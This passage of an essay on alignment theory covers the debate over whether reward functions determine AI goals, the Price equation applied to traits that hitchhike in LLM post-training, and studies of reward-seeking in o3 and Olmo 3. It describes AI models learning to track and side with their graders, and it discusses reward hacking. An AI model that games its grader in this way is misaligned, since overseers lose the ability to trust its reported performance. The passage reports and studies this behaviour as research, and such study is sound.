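Paul Christiano's reply to a draft of the essay narrows the disagreement. Turner had criticized the hope for an objective that captures exactly what people want. Christiano clarified that the reward only needs to track what people want in the situations the AI can bring about, closely enough that the AI can't predict where the two differ. This is a weaker requirement than having a safe optimum over all possible plans, but it becomes harder to satisfy as the AI gets better at predicting.

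One reader agreed that a loss function only shapes a network but concluded that this makes alignment harder, not easier. If the loss doesn't determine the resulting AI's goal, developers have less control than they thought, and the AI's values may be bizarre and hard to work out from the training recipe. Turner's own example, an AI that earns a reward whenever it makes a person smile, is compatible with this worry. The optimum is plainly bad, so the reward fails by Hubinger's definition. Turner replies that we don't know what values such rewards would teach and that the AI might come to care about people, but not knowing gives developers no reason for confidence either.

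Rohin Shah accepts both ways of describing training. He likens the idea that training optimizes a network for low loss to Newtonian mechanics, and likens to quantum mechanics the idea that training makes a series of small changes, each with its own effect on how the network generalizes. The quantum description is more accurate but harder to reason with, so he thinks researchers can use the Newtonian one as long as they are keenly aware that it sometimes fails.

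In the two-weight problem, the Newtonian description correctly predicts that gradient descent will reach a loss of zero from any starting weights. But it doesn't predict the model's answer for the input (1, 0), which depends on the steps the algorithm took. Turner's criticism is therefore strongest when many solutions score equally well, and weakest in cases like chess, where the score covers nearly everything people care about.

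### Predicting which traits training selects

If the steps of training matter this much, researchers need a way to predict their effect. Some have borrowed one from biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which George Price introduced to describe how gene frequencies change under natural selection, to track traits that the reward function doesn't target. In its simplest form, the equation is

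change in the average trait = covariance of trait and fitness ÷ average fitness

Suppose half of a model's answers to programming questions are polite, and the reward is 1 for working code and 0 otherwise. By coincidence, 60% of the polite answers work and 40% of the blunt ones do. The covariance between politeness and reward is 0.05, and the average reward is 0.5. If training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the share of polite answers rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. Politeness wasn't rewarded but spread because it happened to accompany working code, which is why the paper calls such traits hitchhikers. The paper distinguishes this from reward hacking because the trait can spread without being an explicit target of the reward function.

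The equation explains a change after someone has measured the covariance, but the covariance can change as the model learns. For example, once every answer works, politeness no longer correlates with higher reward and stops spreading. So a single measurement early in training may not predict the final model.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is a more ambitious attempt. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The aim is to identify which pressures spread misaligned traits, so that developers can remove the cause instead of treating the symptoms. The framework held up in tests on several models and training set-ups.

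The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model with a similar result, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it starts out very rare.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that in each environment a model has a 1% chance of using a trick that works only there, and a 0.01% chance of reasoning about what the grader rewards, which works in every environment. If the model makes one attempt in each of ten environments, each trick succeeds 0.01 times on average, and reasoning about the grader succeeds 0.001 times. With 100 environments the two are equal, and with 1,000 reasoning about the grader succeeds ten times as often as each trick. If that reasoning is ten times rarer at the start, the break-even point rises from 100 environments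 to 1,000.

Højmark and colleagues measured the growing tendency of OpenAI's o3 to side with its grader. They suspected that reinforcement learning on outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking, because keeping track of the grader reliably earns a high reward under almost any reward function. If so, a better reward function might not remove the pressure toward reward-seeking.

The pressure doesn't seem to have the same effect everywhere. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not replicate the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in too many ways to identify the reason. Still, the result counts against assuming that rewarding correct answers automatically produces reward-seeking.

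The usual remedy for the coin robot is to add many kinds of mazes. If van der Weij and colleagues are right about the effect of variety, this could make the robot more likely to care about its grader than about coins.
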